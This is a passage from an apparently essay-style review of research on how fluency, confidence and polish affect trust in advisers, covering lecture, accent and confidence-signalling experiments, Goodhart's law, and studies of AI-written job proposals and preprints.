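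The last experiment tested whether people discount difficulty when they can see where it comes from. Some students read an essay that was faint and streaky because the printer was low on toner. They rated the author's intelligence higher than students with a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0), as if they had made too much allowance for the printing. This fits the three-step account well, since the text was still hard to read but readers no longer attributed the difficulty to the author.

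The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The samples ranged from 27 to 85 students, all from one university. Oppenheimer reports the main results as statistically significant, but on the usual two-sided tests his figures for the first four experiments give p-values of about .09, .06, .05 and .10. Researchers normally require a value below .05. Only the toner experiment is well below that threshold, and it had the smallest sample. The results also concern needlessly long words. Oppenheimer grants that specialists may find jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign of an outsider.

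If the effect is real, readers may be drawing the wrong conclusion, at least about students. Oppenheimer cites research by James Pennebaker and Laura King in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have better exam grades and scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. A reader who marks down every long word would penalise some of the abler writers. Readers may distinguish words a writer chose from words taken from a thesaurus, but these experiments did not test that.

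### Watching a lecturer

Delivery has a clearer effect in speech. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which a lecturer gave the same explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about half of the content, and those who saw the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. Both groups remembered about a quarter on the test.

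Students also rated the smooth lecturer as better prepared and more effective. They may have been right about her preparation, since a lecturer who stumbles over her notes usually hasn't practised. But they were wrong to take her delivery as evidence of how much they had learned. In a second experiment, students could study a written version of the explanation for as long as they wanted. If clarity makes people stop thinking too soon, as Nguyen suspects, those who had seen the smooth lecturer should have spent less time studying it. The difference in study time was not significant, but one experiment with a one-page text is a weak test of his idea.

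A much older experiment seems to show a more dramatic effect. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. They coached him to be warm and funny while contradicting himself and inventing words, then introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox and read out an impressive list of fictitious achievements. Fifty-five educators and mental health professionals saw the talk, some live and the others on film. Most of their answers on a short questionnaire were favourable, and nobody detected the hoax. The researchers concluded that a charming speaker can "seduce" an audience into thinking it has learned something.

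The study's design cannot support that conclusion. No group heard a dull version of the talk, or a version with real content, so there is nothing to compare the ratings with. The audience might have been responding to the fictitious credentials as much as to the performance. Most importantly, the questionnaire covered things such as whether the speaker was interesting and well organised, and people can enjoy a talk without believing it taught them anything.

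In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students. These students also gave favourable ratings, so the basic result holds up. But when Peer and Babad asked them directly whether they had learned anything, most did not claim that they had. They liked Dr Fox without being deceived in the way the 1973 paper claimed.

The students who watched the cat video did overestimate their learning, possibly because there was something to learn. An audience may notice when a talk has no content, but find it much harder to judge how much of a real explanation they will remember. Dr Allen's patient faces the harder task, because Dr Allen knows medicine and her explanation has plenty of content. Listeners who would recognise a complete fraud could still give a competent-sounding specialist more credit than she deserves.

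### Foreign accents

If statements that are easy to take in seem truer, speakers who are hard to understand should seem less believable, even when they know their subject. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar tested this with foreign accents in 2010. Americans listened to trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel, and marked how true each seemed on a 14-centimetre line. The average was 7.5 for native speakers, 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for those with a heavy one. Listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out the experimenter's statements, so doubts about what foreigners know should not have mattered. In a second experiment, listeners who were told what the study was about corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

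Others have tried to repeat the result and found no effect of accent on such judgements, including André Souza and Arthur Markman in 2013 and Ladina Stocker, with Swiss listeners, in 2017. Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari reported in 2021 that people who had first listened to foreign-accented speech were more willing to believe what accented speakers told them, as the ease account predicts if practice makes the accent easier to follow. The effect may therefore depend on how used listeners are to an accent, but its existence and size remain uncertain.

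The failures offer little comfort to a doctor with a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar designed their experiment to exclude prejudice about what a speaker knows, but patients choosing a doctor can act on that prejudice. Even if accents don't reduce trust by making speech harder to understand, an able doctor could still lose patients because they think foreigners are badly trained.

### When people have better evidence

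In most of these experiments, participants judge obscure trivia or a stranger's essay with almost no evidence besides how easy the wording is to read. It would be surprising if ease had no influence under those conditions. A patient judging an adviser often has more evidence, so it matters how much the effects shrink when other evidence is available.

Ye and colleagues report that explicitly labelling false information as false eliminated the effect of repetition, while labels saying that fact-checkers disputed it had little impact. Asking people to rate a statement's accuracy when they first read it also helps, but paying them to be accurate does not remove the effect. Timing may matter too. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* cites a 2020 study in which a warning that some statements were false worked only if people received it before the first reading. On this evidence, a patient would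 do better to question Dr Allen's explanation when she first hears it than to resolve to be careful when she makes her decision.

Making problems harder to read does not seem to help people solve them. The idea that it might came from a 2007 experiment in which Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Students who read them in a faint, awkward font made fewer mistakes, apparently because the difficulty prompted them to think. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. The font slowed readers slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved. This result does not directly test Oppenheimer's finding about fonts and how clever an author seems.

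Oppenheimer also tested whether simpler wording still helps an author whom readers already have a strong reason to think well of. In the experiment, 39 students read a paragraph of Descartes in a simpler or a more complicated translation, and half knew who had written it. Knowing the author raised his rated intelligence by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, while the simpler translation raised it by about 0.8. The simpler wording helped Descartes about as much as it helped an anonymous author, though with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a difference. If that result holds more widely, a patient who learns that Dr Brook has an excellent record will think much better of him but still mark him down somewhat for being hard to follow.

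## Does sounding sure win trust, and does being wrong lose it?

Dr Allen is easy to follow and also sounds certain. These are separate cues, because she could explain the scan just as smoothly and add that surgery helps six patients in ten. Anyone can claim to be certain, so a patient can rely on her certainty only if the two of them want much the same thing. In 1995 J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen analysed the case in which speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, and gave the confidence heuristic its name.

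### When two people want the same outcome

In Thomas and McFadyen's model, two people face a choice and do best if they agree on the better option. One knows more than the other, but they can't easily put what they know into words and compare it. Thomas and McFadyen assume that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners are persuaded in proportion to that confidence. They proved that a pair who behave this way will reliably reach the best joint decision.

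Suppose Ann and Ben each pick one of two answers. They get 40p each if both are right, 20p each if both are wrong, and nothing if they differ. Ann's information makes her right nine times in ten, while Ben is guessing. If each sticks to their own answer, they differ half the time and average 19p each. They average 30p each if both follow Ben and 38p each if both follow Ann.

So Ben gains by deferring to Ann if he can tell that she knows more, which he judges by her confidence. He also has no reason to bluff, because if he sounded surer than Ann, they would both follow him and he would earn 8p less on average. The rule can still fail when honest people use words differently. If Ben says "definitely" where Ann would say "probably", they will follow the wrong person.

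### Tests with faces and shapes

In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues report the first experiments to test together whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. They paid pairs of students according to the scheme in the example. In the first experiment, each student had a computer-made likeness of a criminal that the other could not see, and the pair had two minutes to talk and find the criminal among nine photographs. On most trials, one student's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none.

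In the second and third experiments, pairs of students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One student in each pair saw a third shape close in size to one of the two, while the other saw one midway between them. In the third experiment, some partners sat in separate rooms and typed messages to each other.

| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, in person or by message |
|---|---|---|---|
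| Students | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Average confidence with strong evidence (0–100) | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence (0–100) | 57 | 68 | 71 |
| Both chose the answer the strong evidence pointed to | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Both chose another answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| They chose differently | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Students with strong evidence were more confident in all three experiments and usually persuaded their partners. In a pilot study, people who worked alone from the weak likenesses picked the right face 7 per cent of the time. Students with the same weak likenesses picked it 60 per cent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

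Persuasion explains only part of the 86 per cent for shapes, because with only two options a student with no useful evidence will often be right by luck (53 per cent of the time in the pilot). Pulford and colleagues count the 32 per cent for faces as wins for the less informed student, but some of the better-informed students probably chose the wrong face without any persuasion, as people working alone from a good likeness did about a quarter of the time.

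It is also unclear what persuaded the students' partners. The experimenters varied the students' evidence, not how sure they sounded, and collected the confidence ratings after the discussion. Partners may have responded to something else that accompanies good evidence, such as a convincing description of an ear. In the third experiment, pairs who typed did about as well as pairs who could see and hear each other, so the effect doesn't require a firm voice or a steady gaze. The typed conversations seldom mentioned confidence. The better-informed student usually suggested an answer first (on 73 per cent of trials, in person and by message combined). Answering first requires no knowledge, but students who did it more often were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak, with correlations of about .4.

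Students with dominant personalities were more persuasive than others when their evidence was weak, but not when it was strong. This exception to a good overall result was small, but it appeared even though nobody had anything to gain from misleading a partner.

### When interests conflict

A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has partly different interests from her patient. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) gave pairs of students the shape task again but made it profitable to mislead a partner. In a prize draw, students could win £30 each if both were right, or £20 each if both were wrong. If only one was right, that student could win £60 and leave the partner with £10 or nothing. The experimenters never told students whether their answers were right.

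The better-informed student opened with the right answer on 63 per cent of trials and with a wrong one on 6 per cent. On the other 31 per cent, the student did not suggest an answer first. The researchers interpret this silence as a way to deceive a partner by seeming unsure. But better-informed students also let their partners go first on 27 per cent of trials in the earlier experiment, where deceiving a partner would have cost both students money. Most of the silence may therefore have been innocent. The lies are clearer evidence of deception, and students who kept up their lies averaged about £54, compared with £36 for those who were honest throughout.

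Honest students also lost some of their influence. When they gave the right answer at the start and stuck to it, a fifth of their partners still wrote down the wrong one, apparently because they suspected a trick.

People also adjust their stated confidence to suit their interests. In Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), participants took an IQ test and then told a potential rival how well they thought they had done, before a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when they would benefit from the rival staying out of the contest, and both men and women understated it when they would benefit from the rival entering.

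### Overconfidence and status

Suppose two financial advisers each name the same twenty shares as likely to rise, and fourteen do. One gave each share a 70 per cent chance of rising and the other gave each 95 per cent. They were right equally often, but only the first is calibrated. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to choose between hypothetical advisers who differed in roughly this way, and people preferred the overconfident one. Price and Stone concluded that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Pulford and colleagues point out that research of this kind has usually involved imaginary decisions with no money at stake.

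Cameron Anderson and three colleagues found a similar preference in real groups in 2012. In one of their six studies, they measured MBA students' overconfidence by asking which historical names, events and books they recognised from a list that included invented ones. At the end of the term, the students who had claimed to know the most invented items had the highest status in their project teams. In another of the studies, overconfident people behaved in ways that others associate with competence, such as speaking more and seeming at ease, which may explain their higher status.

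These teammates had little chance to find out how much each person knew. Their good opinion of the overconfident students may only show how people respond to confidence they can't check. It would take other evidence to know whether that opinion lasts once people learn the truth.

### What an exposed mistake costs

In 2007 and 2008, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published experiments in which people judged witnesses who turned out to have made a mistake. The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more believable.

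Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, describe a later experiment by Tenney's group. Two witnesses disagree about whether Tyler or Kenny hit a ball through a window. Both are sure who did it and that the day was sunny. The witness who accuses Tyler is also sure that the ball was red, while the one who accuses Kenny thinks that "maybe" it was blue. Adults at first believed the witness who was sure of everything, but most switched to the other after learning that the day had been sunny but the ball was white.

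Both witnesses had been wrong about the ball, so the adults must have considered more than the number of errors. They seem to have reasoned that someone who hedges when her memory is poor probably remembers well when she doesn't hedge, which makes her accusation of Kenny more credible. This reasoning takes some effort. Adults who had to keep something else in mind at the same time went on believing the witness who had been sure of everything.

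Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found the same penalty for advisers. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who proved inaccurate had little credibility. But when information about accuracy was missing or cost money, people judged advisers by their confidence. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying her record, so a confident adviser's errors may go unnoticed because people don't check.

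Some advisers act as if they expect to lose trust if they make mistakes. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an investment game in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns. To stay credible, leaders sometimes held back advice to invest, even though giving it might have made them money.

However, in 2013 Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore found almost no penalty for being exposed as overconfident. In three studies, group members learned how well their overconfident peers had actually performed, and still thought well of them. Kennedy and her colleagues concluded that people gain more status from overconfidence than they lose when it is discovered.

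Tenney, Anderson, Moore and two colleagues explained part of the difference in 2019. Participants judged potential collaborators or advisers, some overconfident and some cautious, before and after learning how well those people had done. Overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones, whether they stated their confidence or showed it only in their manner. After learning the results, participants thought less of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. But they still preferred people who had only looked confident to cautious ones, unless the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

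People can check a statement such as "I got nine out of ten" against the score, but a relaxed posture gives them nothing to check. This fits the witness experiments, where every claim was explicit, and may explain why confident members of Kennedy's groups kept their standing. The studies also differ in what people were judging. A juror wants to know whether to believe a particular accusation, while a teammate may also value a confident person's energy or company, which a poor test score doesn't disprove.

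If Dr Allen says that her patient will be walking without pain by June, the patient can hold her to it, but if she only smiles and speaks firmly, the patient may still trust her after the operation has failed. By this reasoning, a confident doctor who avoids specific predictions gets most of the trust that confidence brings, with little risk of losing it when a treatment fails.

### How children use confidence and hesitation

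Children start to rely on confidence early. Birch and colleagues cite research in which two-year-olds preferred to copy people who looked sure of themselves. Five- and six-year-olds also heard the story about the ball and the window, but they kept believing the witness who was sure of everything, even after learning that the ball was white.

Children can look past a speaker's confidence at a younger age when the evidence of a mistake is simpler. In another experiment that Birch and colleagues describe, one speaker said confidently that whales live in the ground, while another said very hesitantly that they live in the water. The speakers then gave different names for an unfamiliar animal, one still confident and the other still hesitant. Five-year-olds preferred the hesitant speaker's answer, while four-year-olds showed no preference.

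Birch and colleagues tested 662 children aged 3 to 12 in three experiments. In the first, children watched a video of two women talking about what was in closed boxes. One woman said a box certainly held a rabbit, and the other wondered whether it might hold a puppy. Some children saw that both women had looked inside, which justified the first woman's confidence. Others saw that neither had looked, which made the second woman's hesitation appropriate. The researchers then asked the children which woman was smarter and which one they would rather learn from.

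Across the experiments, children from about age four preferred a person whose confidence was justified to one whose confidence was not. But even seven- and eight-year-olds did not distinguish between someone who hesitated for a good reason and someone who hesitated despite knowing the answer. It seems harder to credit justified doubt than to penalize unjustified certainty. The boxes may also have made the task easier than the witness story, because children could see whether each woman had a basis for her claim and didn't have to infer it from a mistake about something else.

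### Correcting for an overconfident adviser

Adults can recognise overconfidence and still make too little allowance for it. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured this allowance in two experiments with 89 participants. On each trial, a cloud of dots appeared for half a second, with some dots moving in one direction and the rest flickering at random. Participants drew a line to show the direction and estimated how likely it was to be within ten degrees of the true one. They then saw an artificial adviser's line and its stated confidence, drew a final line, and learned the true direction.

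Every participant worked with seven advisers for 54 trials each. The researchers modelled each adviser on the participant's own performance. One was a copy, and the others each differed from the participant in one respect. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two more were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less confident. The last two matched the participant's overall accuracy and average confidence, but one was more confident when it was right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

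To find out how an ideal decision-maker would use this advice, the researchers built a statistical model of one. The model starts with no information about the participant or the adviser. After each trial, it uses the true direction to update its estimates of how accurate each is, how confident each tends to be, and how closely their confidence follows their accuracy. On the next trial, it combines the two lines and the two confidence ratings, weighted by these estimates, to find the most probable direction. The model uses only information that the participant also had.

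In the first experiment, advice raised participants' accuracy from 42 per cent to 51 per cent. On average, they moved about 36 per cent of the way towards the adviser's line, although moving halfway would have been about right, since advisers were on average as accurate as participants. Participants gave more weight to advisers who were more confident overall, even when these were no more accurate. They made some allowance for an adviser's habit of overstating its confidence, but much less than the model did.

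Participants also responded too weakly when an adviser was surer than usual on a particular trial, even though it was often more likely to be right on those trials. They paid too much attention to how confident the adviser was in general and too little to when it was confident. A patient would make the same mistake if she preferred Dr Allen, who usually sounds certain, and ignored the one occasion when Dr Brook was sure.

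Poor knowledge of the advisers does not seem to explain most of these errors. In the first experiment, participants had to learn about the advisers from the results. In the second, the researchers told participants each adviser's accuracy and average confidence beforehand, and showed them a graph of how well its confidence predicted whether its answers were correct. Participants still made nearly the same errors, and their overall use of advice was not significantly closer to the ideal.

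The overconfident adviser's extra influence did little measurable harm. With that adviser, participants' final accuracy was not significantly below the model's. They fell furthest short of the model with the most accurate adviser, by 12 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second, because they trusted their own judgement too much. An overconfident adviser may do more damage where people can't form their own judgement, as with a scan they can't read. Zonca and colleagues caution that people may use advice differently when tasks are more ambiguous or feedback is poorer, and that the study's artificial advisers had no intentions or reputations.

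### Do people dislike uncertainty itself?

Listeners don't seem to dislike uncertain advice in itself, so Dr Brook may not lose patients by giving it. In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported eleven studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not think less of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When participants had to choose between an adviser who gave uncertain advice and one who gave certain advice, they tended to choose the uncertain one.

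Gaertig and Simmons distinguish an adviser's confidence in her advice from how certain she makes the outcome sound. A doctor who says firmly that an operation helps six patients in ten sounds as if she knows the figures. If she says "I could be wrong", she expresses doubt about herself without telling the patient the odds. Dr Brook might therefore do better to say that muscle strain explains about seven in ten cases like this one, if that is true, than to offer a general apology.

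The finding may not carry over fully to diagnosis. People know forecasts can fail, so a forecaster who gives a probability seems sensible. But a patient may think her back has a definite fault that a good doctor could see, and she might take a probability as a sign that the doctor hasn't found it.

### What the listener has to find out

Confident advisers lose trust over their mistakes only if listeners learn, soon and clearly, that the advice was wrong. Suppose a surgeon always says she is 90 per cent sure, and a patient wonders whether she is right 90 per cent of the time or only 70. One clear mistake is three times as likely if she is right only 70 per cent of the time (30 per cent against 10). If the patient could see ten results and three were mistakes, the odds that the surgeon is overconfident would rise by a factor of about 4.6.

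Patients seldom see clearly whether their surgeon was right. Suppose an overconfident surgeon is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and a calibrated one in 10 per cent. Suppose also that pain persists in 60 per cent of patients whose surgeon was wrong and in 40 per cent of those whose surgeon was right, because some backs heal slowly even after the right treatment. Pain would then persist in 46 per cent of the overconfident surgeon's patients and 42 per cent of the calibrated surgeon's, so a patient still in pain should raise her odds that her surgeon was overconfident by only about a tenth. These figures are invented, but they show how one adviser can be wrong three times as often as another and leave clients with almost no evidence of it.

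Delay makes the problem worse, because the patient has to choose a surgeon before she learns the result. Other people could learn from her experience, but only if they knew both what the surgeon had promised and how the operation turned out. Even quick, clear feedback doesn't guarantee a full correction. Participants in the dot experiments saw the right answer within seconds and still gave the overconfident adviser too much credit for its confidence.

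## What happens to a cue once people are rewarded for producing it?

The artificial advisers in the dot experiments had fixed habits and could not act more confident to win more trust, but Dr Allen can. If patients prefer doctors who sound fluent and certain, she and her competitors have a reason to work on sounding that way. How much patients lose depends largely on whether all the doctors improve at this by the same amount.

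### A model of an impression

Suppose that the impression a doctor makes, S, is the sum of her quality, Q, and her polish, P:

S = Q + P

Quality is her competence expressed as a number, and polish here stands for everything in her manner and presentation that has nothing to do with competence. Both average zero across doctors. They are also independent, so a patient who somehow knew a doctor's polish would learn nothing from it about her quality. The variances q and p measure how much doctors differ in quality and in polish. The patient observes only S, and her best estimate of quality is

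expected Q, given S = S × q/(q + p)

The fraction is the share of the variation in impressions that comes from quality. If q and p are both 1, the share is a half, and an impression of 2 implies an expected quality of 1. If p rises to 3, the share falls to a quarter, and the same impression implies an expected quality of only 0.5. The formula is exact if quality and polish both follow bell curves, and otherwise gives the best straight-line estimate. Comparisons between doctors also become less reliable. With bell curves, the more impressive of two doctors is the better one 75 per cent of the time when p is 1, but only 67 per cent when p is 3.

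Now suppose that every doctor takes the same speaking course and gains 2 points of polish. With q and p at 1, patients who haven't heard about the course will overestimate every doctor by 1 point. Once they notice that the average doctor now makes an impression of 2, they can subtract 2 and judge as well as they did before. The doctors have spent money and evenings on the course and gained nothing, but patients would have underestimated any doctor who skipped it.

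Patients can't correct for a course that helps some doctors more than others. Suppose it adds 2.8 points of polish to half the doctors and none to the rest, regardless of their quality. Patients can subtract the average gain of 1.4, but they don't know which doctors gained. The variance of polish rises from 1 to about 3, and at that variance an impression 2 points above average implies an expected quality of 0.5.

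Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse this kind of inequality. They distinguish a person's natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, from her gaming ability, which is how easily she can do more than that. As the stakes rise, her behaviour reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action. As a rough illustration, suppose a doctor's fluency equals her natural fluency plus her gaming ability multiplied by the size of the reward, and that the two traits vary equally and independently among doctors. Natural fluency then accounts for all of the variation in fluency when there is no reward, half when the reward is 1, and a fifth when it is 2.

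When patients discount fluency, advisers have less reason to produce it, which limits the damage. But in Frankel and Kartik's model, higher stakes still leave observers knowing less about people's natural actions, meaning what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone. The damage would be smaller if knowledge made it easier to speak fluently, as ability makes it easier to get an education in Spence's model.

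Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people watch can leave the original observers worse informed. A clinic's managers might learn a lot about its doctors by sitting in on consultations. If the clinic then put recordings online to attract patients, the doctors would have more reason to try to look competent, and the managers might learn less by sitting in.

### When everyone sounds fluent

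An equal rise in polish did no lasting harm in the model because impressions could rise without limit, but many cues have a ceiling. Once a letter has no spelling mistakes, its spelling can't improve, and a listener may notice only whether an explanation was fluent.

In the earlier example, half of all advisers are competent. Suppose training raises the share who sound fluent from 80 to 95 per cent among the competent and from 30 to 90 per cent among the others. A fluent adviser's chance of being competent then falls from 73 to about 51 per cent, so a listener learns almost nothing from fluency. A halting answer is still informative, because incompetent advisers are twice as likely to give one, but fewer than 8 advisers in 100 do, so the listener may never hear one.

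### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The model captures only some of the ways a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law that cover a wider range. They use "regulator" for whoever relies on the proxy, which could be a clinic hiring doctors or a patient choosing one.

The failure in the model is regressional Goodhart, because choosing by impression means choosing partly for polish. If a clinic hires the most impressive of 100 applicants, with q and p at 1, it can expect an impression of about 3.5 but a quality of only about 1.8. The best doctor among the 100 would have a quality of about 2.5. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. But the discount only corrects the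 clinic's expectations and leaves the same applicant at the top of its list.

Regressional Goodhart can be much worse if a few people have extraordinary polish. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares different distributions of the gap between measure and goal. If the gap follows a bell curve, the effect is weak and a higher score still suggests higher quality. But if extreme gaps are much more common than extreme quality, the relationship can reverse among the top scores, so that the most impressive advisers are worse than slightly less impressive ones.

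In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Among ordinary doctors, those who hesitate less may well know more. But even the best doctor sees patients whose symptoms she can't explain, so one who has never hesitated in a thousand consultations is probably not the best. A patient who looked for the least hesitant doctor in the country might therefore choose one who doesn't listen.

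Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator changes the proxy and expects the goal to change with it. Suppose a clinic notices that its best doctors explain things smoothly. Long practice has given them both good judgement and fluency. If the clinic sends all its doctors on a speaking course, their explanations will improve, but the inexperienced ones will still lack the practice that builds judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on AI training, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but lengthening an answer does not make it better.

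In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's exploits the proxy. The regulator may create the problem with an incentive, as when a clinic pays a bonus for high patient ratings and a doctor hands the form only to patients who have thanked her. People can also exploit a proxy without such an incentive. Suppose a drug company knows that audiences trust polished speakers, so it pays only polished doctors who are enthusiastic about its drug to give talks. Audiences who choose whom to believe by polish will then tend to choose the company's speakers, even if polish is unrelated to enthusiasm for the drug among doctors in general. This can happen even if every speaker is sincere and none changes her manner.

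### Competition for clients

Advisers who compete for clients have a strong reason to exaggerate their confidence, which takes no effort. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had participants try to sell advice. In one study the sellers competed for customers, and in another each seller was paired with a single customer. Sellers were overconfident in both studies, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they had competitors, and in a third study competition had this effect even when the advisers differed in quality.

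Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers attribute overconfident advice to clients' failure to hold advisers accountable for it. Competition also encourages overconfidence, because an adviser who honestly says she is 70 per cent sure may lose customers to equally well-informed rivals who say they are 90 per cent sure.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when he collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Media attention may have made them overconfident, or producers may have invited people who already sounded sure. Either way, viewers had more reason than usual to doubt the confidence of the experts they heard most often.

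### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Good writing used to be harder to produce than a confident tone, but large language models have made it easy. Two large studies compare what writing revealed when people did and didn't use these models.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that wrote a proposal for them.

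Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job. One criterion, for example, was whether the proposal showed that the applicant had read the details and understood how difficult the task was. Proposals almost identical to another by the same applicant got no credit for tailoring. The site's records also showed how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

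| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired applicant's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per point of score | +1.7 percentage points | about zero |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was good evidence of competence because it took effort. An applicant's proposals scored higher when she spent longer on them, and applicants who spent longer were more likely to do the job well if hired. A minute or two of care was apparently enough to distinguish the better applicants. But among proposals written with the site's AI button, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent.

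The proposals' scores varied more than before, so this cue did not fail because everyone had reached the top score. The case looks more like the unequal speaking course, since some applicants used AI heavily and others wrote for themselves.

Employers may also have read less carefully, because the average job now received 63 applications instead of 29. That could explain why they gave less weight to a good proposal, but not why good proposals stopped predicting good work. The later figure for finished jobs comes from only 1,659 hired applicants, but that is enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. The evidence is still limited because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

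Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals gave employers no information about applicants. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Applicants' reputations and other visible details helped little because they accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Employers were almost no worse off, because they hired less able people but paid them less. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight.

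### Research papers

In science, the cue was complex writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the words in each abstract whether the authors had used a language model. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and treated a preprint as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

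More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers apparently written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. They also found it when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

The model at the start of this section predicts that a cue will weaken when polish becomes easy to produce, but not that it will reverse. One possible explanation is that more complex prose is a sign that authors left more of the writing to the AI, and that authors with weaker research did this more. Another is that reviewers had begun to recognise and dislike AI prose, in which case their decisions are a biased measure of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises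 weak research. If so, it didn't disguise it well from reviewers, who were more likely to reject these papers. They also caution that their results are not causal and that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edited the AI's text. The AI models available by mid-2024 also wrote much less well than today's.

Losing the old cue has some benefit, because it partly measured the author's command of English. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) classified over a million academic authors as native or non-native English speakers and found that language models had narrowed the gap in vocabulary variety between the two groups. In the model, AI that removes differences in polish reduces p, so impressions should reveal more about quality. This holds only if AI improves the English and leaves differences in substance visible. AI that also fills gaps in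 the argument may hide differences in quality.

### Do readers adapt?

Employers on Freelancer.com adapted fairly quickly. Before ChatGPT, scoring three points higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 to 40 per cent. The advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10 per cent once the site had its own writing button. The data contain fewer than two jobs per employer, so few employers can have learned from a series of bad hires. Many had probably heard about ChatGPT or noticed a change in the proposals. Adapting stopped them from relying on a bad cue but didn't help them find the able applicants.

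Readers still respond to polish when they have no particular reason to suspect AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the United Kingdom wrote paragraphs about political questions. Each writer also received an AI-written version of their paragraph and could edit it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. With AI, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed better educated.

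Writers who had seemed unconfident on their own gained about 18 points of apparent confidence from AI, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Apparent confidence therefore varies less between writers and clusters nearer the top of its range, as in the ceiling example. In a further study, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI had done more to distort how those writers came across.

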